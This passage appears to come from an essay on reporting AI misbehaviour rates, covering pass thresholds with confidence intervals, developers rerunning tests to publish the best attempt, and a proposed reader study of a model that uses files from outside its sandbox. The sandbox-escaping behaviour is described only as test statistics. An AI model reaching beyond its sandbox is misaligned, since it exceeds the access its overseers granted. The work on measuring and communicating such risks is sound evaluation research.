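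A threshold also needs a rule for sampling error. If the threshold applies to the upper end of the interval, as in the table of nine elements, a small test counts against the developer. Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% on 359 scenarios has an upper end of 5.4%, so the model would fail a 5% limit. With the same rate on 1,000 scenarios, the upper end would be 4.4% and the model would pass. This gives a developer that believes its model is safe a reason to test it more.

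A developer may have a reason to test its model more than once and publish the best attempt. A model with a 30% chance of passing a test has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. The developer should therefore fix the number of scenarios in advance and report every attempt.

Thresholds make a graded rate usable, but they reduce it to a yes or no. A model with an upper end of 4.9% keeps its passwords and one at 5.1% loses them, although the two are practically the same. The model at 5.1% also gets the same treatment as one at 44%. A customer could reduce this problem by using several thresholds, such as keeping extra logs above 1%, requiring approval above 5% and withholding passwords above 20%. Models just above and below each threshold would still be treated differently, so the report should print the rate beside the verdict.

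### An experiment to test the format

The format is based on experiments about medicines, climate and intelligence forecasts, so it needs to be tested on AI misbehavior. The test design below is also a proposal, and nobody has run it.

Each participant would read about one model that used files from outside its sandbox in 0, 1, 10, 100 or 500 of 1,000 scenarios. These are rates of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50%. Each person should see only one rate, because people who see several can compare them, and most readers of a news story can't. The researchers would also assign each participant at random to one of four formats:

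- a headline stating only that the model did, or did not, use outside files
- the headline with a percentage
- the one-sentence public version, with the count, condition and an earlier model's rate
- the public version with a 5% limit and the action it triggers

The headline alone is the same for every rate above zero, so it needs only two groups. The other three formats need five each, which makes 17 groups. The earlier model's rate should stay at 3% throughout. If participants use that rate only to decide whether the new model is better or worse, they will react the same way to 0.1% as to 1%, and the same way to 10% as to 50%.

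Participants would first estimate how many times the model would misuse files in another 1,000 scenarios like those in the test. Their estimates should rise in proportion to the rate. To check this, researchers could plot the logarithm of the estimate against the logarithm of the rate, leaving out zero, and measure the slope. A slope of 1 means that estimates rise in proportion to the rate, and a slope of 0 means that participants ignore it. For the statin patients who compared "common" and "rare" side effects, the equivalent slope was about 0.14 with words and 0.29 with numbers, so a format that reached 0.8 would be a large improvement.

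They would then rate their worry from 0 to 100. There is no correct slope, so it is more useful to measure where worry rises. If nearly all of the increase comes between 0 and 0.1%, participants are treating all nonzero rates as about equally bad. If worry stays flat until 10%, they are treating small rates as zero.

Finally, participants would decide whether to pay $25,000 a year for someone to supervise the model. They would learn that their company expects 1,000 situations like those in the test each year, that each misuse costs $500, and that supervision prevents all of them. Supervision then costs less than the misuse it prevents only if the misuse rate is above 5%. Someone trying to minimize cost should decline it at 1%, where the expected loss is $5,000, and buy it at 10%, where the loss is $50,000. The share of participants who decline at 1% and buy at 10% would show whether a format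 helps people act on the number. Some may buy supervision even at 1% because they object to the behavior itself, so the researchers should ask participants for their reasons.

The study would need to be fairly large because it mainly tests whether the gap in readers' worry between two rates is wider under one format than another. If worry scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 10-point difference in that gap with 80% probability takes about 280 people per group, or roughly 4,800 in total.

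If the percentage alone works as well as the public sentence, developers should cut the extra words. The version with the 5% limit could still fail if it improves participants' decisions about supervision but makes them equally worried by rates of 10% and 50%. They would then be treating the rate as a yes or no again, with the cutoff at 5% instead of zero.
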